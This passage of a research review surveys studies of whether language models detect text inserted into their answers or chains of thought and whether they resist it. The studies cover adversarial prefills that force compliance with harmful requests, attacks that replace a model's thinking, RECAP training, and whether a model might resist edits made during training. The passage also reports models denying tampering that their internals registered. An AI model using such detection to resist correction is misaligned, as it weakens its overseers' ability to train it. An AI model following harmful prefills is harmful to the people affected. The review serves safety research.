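They also studied how a model reports an insertion when asked. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and began its answer with the inserted words "Haggis is". The model correctly reported the insertion. They then replaced its stored internal representation of the question with the one it forms when asked to describe haggis. Across five such topics, the replacement reduced the probability of reporting an insertion from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 for four topics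 and 0.16 for the fifth. The model was apparently comparing the answer with a stored trace of what it had been about to say.

The replacement worked even when the experimenters made it after the answer was complete, so the model seems to make this comparison only when it has to report. The parts of the representation that track entropy and surprise had no effect on the report. A model's uncertainty can therefore rise after foreign text without the model identifying that text as foreign.

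Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) had found a similar dependence on earlier internal states in Claude models. The model had to say what word a sentence brought to mind, but the experimenter forced its reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually called it an accident. If the experimenter added a pattern of activity representing "bread" to the model's internal state before the forced word, the model more often said that it had meant it, and sometimes invented a reason. Adding the pattern afterwards, during the follow-up question, did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended on something from before the reply as well as on the text.

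Lindsey describes these abilities as highly unreliable. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated experiments of this kind on many models and concluded that other factors explain much of the apparent introspection. Self-reports can also miss information that the model has. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied that anyone had altered its internal activity, even though its middle layers clearly registered the change.

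### What open models miss

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four large open models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) notice edits to their thinking. They edited half of the thinking texts and warned the models that the text might have been changed. Accuracy at detecting edits was usually only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, and the difference was often not significant. On two of the three question sets, most results were no better than chance even when the second half of the thinking was missing. Without the warning, accuracy was at chance.

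The models were also no better at detecting edits to their own thinking than edits to another model's, so Napa and colleagues conclude that the models notice odd reasoning in general. When told that one step had changed, the models located an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. They located a deleted or paraphrased step only a few percent of the time. Training procedures mostly insert relevant hints and corrections, which this evidence suggests are much harder to spot than irrelevant steps.

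Harmful insertions give models a more obvious cue. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) forced ten open models to begin answers to harmful requests with words of compliance, then asked whether they had intended the answers. When the forced words changed whether the model refused, the models claimed 25.3% of the answers as intended. Qwen3-14B was best at distinguishing inserted from natural answers, but it still claimed 12.7% of the inserted ones. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters barely distinguished the two, and some claimed inserted answers more often than natural ones.

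Much of this apparent recognition seems to be a reaction to harmful content. When Nguyen and colleagues removed from six models the internal direction most closely associated with refusing requests, the difference between the models' claims about inserted and natural answers almost disappeared. Removing random directions also narrowed the difference in four models, so the refusal direction is probably not the whole explanation. When the inserted opening was harmless, the Qwen models no longer distinguished the two kinds of answer, but two Gemma models still did. The wording of the question also mattered. Three of the larger Qwen models almost always denied that anyone had tampered with their answers, but called many of the same answers accidental.

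Outsiders cannot easily repeat these tests on the newest closed models. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Preserved thinking*, Claude models from Fable 5.1 onwards can reuse earlier thinking only if nothing before it has changed. Otherwise, Anthropic's system rejects the request or drops the thinking. The rule is meant to stop others from training models on Claude's reasoning, but it also blocks some of the edits needed to test prefill awareness. The results for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may therefore underestimate what current models can do.

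### Recovery without special training

Reasoning models often recover from inserted text, whether or not they can identify it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct solutions by nine open models, cut the thinking at five points from 10% to 90% of its length, made one of seven changes and sampled eight continuations. They counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations were correct.

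Most models almost always recovered on mathematics, science and logic problems, but recovery was less reliable after early changes and in the smallest model. When von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps and let the models reason between them, the two strongest models still answered more than 99% of the problems correctly. The test includes only problems that every model had already solved, so it does not show how well models recover on problems near the limit of their ability, where training procedures usually insert help.

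Recovery can also require much more thinking. The table shows how much the length of the model's own thinking changed for the smallest model and one of the strongest.

| Change to the thinking | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct next step by another model | +14% | +8% |
| Paraphrase of all thinking so far | −37% | −44% |
| Random characters in the last step | +111% | +6% |
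| Unrelated encyclopedia text | +665% | +167% |
| Wrong next step | +32% | +16% |
| Invented mathematical fact | +66% | +18% |
| Start of reasoning about another topic | +146% | +35% |

Expressions of doubt seem to help models recover. Without insertions, about 15% of sentences questioned the preceding reasoning. This share rose sharply after most insertions and returned to normal within about five sentences. In one example, a model wrote "Wait" after a correct step inserted from another model, checked the step and carried on. A model can check its own mistakes in the same way, so this kind of doubt does not require it to work out who wrote the step.

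Paraphrasing the models' own thinking had the opposite effect. It kept the content but removed most of the hesitation, leaving doubt in only 7% of sentences, and the models continued in the same confident style. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than wrong steps or invented facts did. Expert solutions are often written without hesitation too, so using them as openings might suppress the checking that a model needs later. This is a conjecture, because the experiment did not use expert solutions as the paraphrased text.

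Forcing the word "Wait" after the inserted reasoning helped mainly when that reasoning was about another topic. On logic problems, it raised robustness by 20.5 percentage points when off-topic reasoning was inserted early in the thinking, but by only about one point when the early insertion was a wrong step or an invented fact. The word prompts a model to look back, but finding an error that looks plausible still depends on how capable the model is.

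The capability of the model continuing the thinking mattered much more than which model had written it. QwQ-32B was robust on 97.1% of problems when it continued from the 1.5B model's edited thinking and on 99.3% when it continued from its own. The 1.5B model was robust on only 67.1% when it continued from QwQ-32B's thinking.

### Rewarding recovery with RECAP

Models recover less well when the misleading text comes at the start and concerns safety, where no calculation exposes the mistake. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models tended to follow whatever reasoning they were given. When four models were given the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning, their average share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 58% to 37%. Starting from a safer model's reasoning raised the average for four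 models from 44% to 64%.

RECAP, a training method that first appeared in October 2025, starts the model's thinking with inserted reasoning that points towards the wrong response. The inserted reasoning leads towards compliance if the request is harmful, and towards an unnecessary refusal if the request is harmless but sounds dangerous. The model writes the rest of its thinking and the response, and the reward depends only on the response. A rollout that follows the inserted reasoning scores badly, while one that changes course can score well.

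The training algorithm is DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With ℓ as the length of the inserted opening (zero for ordinary prompts) and the other symbols as in GRPO, the objective is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}(T_i-\ell)}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=\ell+1}^{T_i}L_{i,t}\right]$$

RECAP applies importance ratios and advantages only to the tokens after the opening, and counts only those tokens in the denominator. The opening stays in the context, so RECAP optimises the guided objective, but with wrong guidance.

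The main experiment used 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems without insertions. The table compares the untrained models with models trained on these prompts using DAPO or RECAP. The trained models' scores are averages of three runs. The first four rows show the percentage of safe responses, the next two the percentage of helpful responses to harmless requests, and the last the percentage of correct answers.

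| Test | 8B, untrained | 8B, DAPO | 8B, RECAP | 14B, untrained | 14B, DAPO | 14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 68.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| The same, with a misleading opening | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 | 49.2 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| Disguised requests (WildJailbreak) | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 | 34.4 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Disguised requests (Fortress) | 60.8 | 68.9 | 86.8 | 57.9 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
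| Harmless requests (XSTest) | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Harmless requests (Fortress) | 90.0 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 97.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 |

The gain with a misleading opening is unsurprising because RECAP trains on that task, though the test openings came from a different model. The gains on disguised requests are more informative because those tests inserted nothing into the model's thinking. On plain harmful requests, ordinary training had already brought both models close to 100%, so RECAP could add little.

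Peng and colleagues varied the frequency and length of the inserted openings on the 8B model, using only the harmful and harmless requests and inserting openings only for the harmful ones. Safety improved as the share of harmful requests with an opening rose from zero, then declined at high shares. With openings on every harmful request, the model had no practice at beginning safe reasoning on its own. Larger shares also made it refuse more harmless requests, so Peng and colleagues chose to insert openings for half of the harmful requests. Longer openings generally worked better between 100 and 500 words, but at 700 words both safety and helpfulness fell.

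Replacing the misleading openings with safe reasoning gave worse results than inserting nothing. A model given the start of a safe answer can earn the reward by continuing it, so it learns little about how to be safe without it. Misleading openings avoid this dependence on helpful edits because the model earns no reward by relying on them.

RECAP also resisted attempts to defeat it. In one test, the attackers supplied all of the thinking and the model wrote only the final response. The two models trained with RECAP stayed safe in 98.1% and 96.5% of cases, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% when trained with DAPO. In another test, repeatedly restarting the misleading reasoning lowered the 8B RECAP model's score only from 98.7% to 97.4% over three rounds. The RECAP models also scored higher than the DAPO models on five kinds of disguised request that were not in the training data for either.

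The test with fully replaced thinking suggests that RECAP does more than teach models to reconsider, since the model had no chance to do so in its thinking. RECAP may also make the response depend less on the thinking before it. That would help against an attacker, but might make the thinking a poorer guide to what the model will do.

### Whether recognition causes resistance

None of these studies shows a model resisting a training edit because it recognises the edit. RECAP has the most relevant setup, since it inserts text during reinforcement learning, but it rewards recovery whatever the cause. A model that distrusts unsafe reasoning from any source would score as well as one that detects the insertion. Whether the training openings came from a Qwen or a Llama model also made little difference, which is more consistent with the model responding to content than to an author's style. PrefixRL's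 model likewise learned to abandon a poor strategy in its opening because other strategies earned more reward.

Wang and colleagues measured recognition and resistance in the same trials. They counted a model as resisting if its final preference departed from the inserted one. Across models, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.08. For Opus 4.5, one occurred without the other in about a third of the trials or more:

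| Inserted text | Reported but followed | Resisted but not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Unfinished thinking | 11% | 25% |
| Complete earlier answer | 4% | 28% |

Detection and resistance depended on different cues. Foreign wording made Opus 4.5 more likely to report an insertion but had no clear effect on whether it resisted. Text that opposed the model's usual preference raised the odds of resistance more than thirtyfold but did not double the odds of detection. Resistance may therefore be little more than the model returning to what it would normally say.

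Even when a model both resists an insertion and reports it, recognizing the insertion may not have caused the resistance, because the model answers before anyone asks about insertions. In Asvin G. and Lindsey's experiment, the model compared the text with its earlier intention only when it had to report. If Claude works in the same way, it could have recognized the insertions in these trials only after resisting them.

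Training a model to disown inserted text can also weaken its resistance to following that text. Nguyen and colleagues trained nine models to disown inserted answers when asked whether they had meant them. All six models with at least 8 billion parameters got better at this, but the improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering. Most of the nine also became more likely to follow harmful openings, and the largest increase was 28.6 percentage points, for Gemma-3-27B. The training loss applied only to the later report, not to the inserted words, but the same parameters produce both the report and the continuation, so training on one changed the other.

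The best evidence that a model's beliefs about insertion can affect its behaviour is an experiment in which Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 that some of its text might be inserted. With the warning, the model's resistance to opposing text rose by 17 to 45 points and its detection of inserted text by 24 to 28 points. But the warning also told the model to refuse to be steered by such text, so it may simply have followed that instruction. The rate at which the model changed its position when its earlier answers had not been edited also rose, from 1% to 12%. The warning described the insertions as an attack and did not mention training.

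Behaviour that looks like resistance to training can have simpler causes. The larger model that Mahdavi and colleagues tried to guide often resumed its previous approach despite the hints, but its preceding text already made that approach the likely continuation. A model that keeps reasoning after a forced stop (reasoning leakage) also undoes part of an edit, but this can happen just because its solution is unfinished.

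A direct test would insert the same text each time and vary only whether the model has reason to believe that it is in training and that the text is part of the procedure. The experimenters would then suppress the internal comparison that helps the model recognize inserted text, as Asvin G. and Lindsey did, and check whether the model still resists the text. They would also have to repeat the test with harmless and correct insertions, because a model has good reason to reject harmful or mistaken text whoever wrote it.
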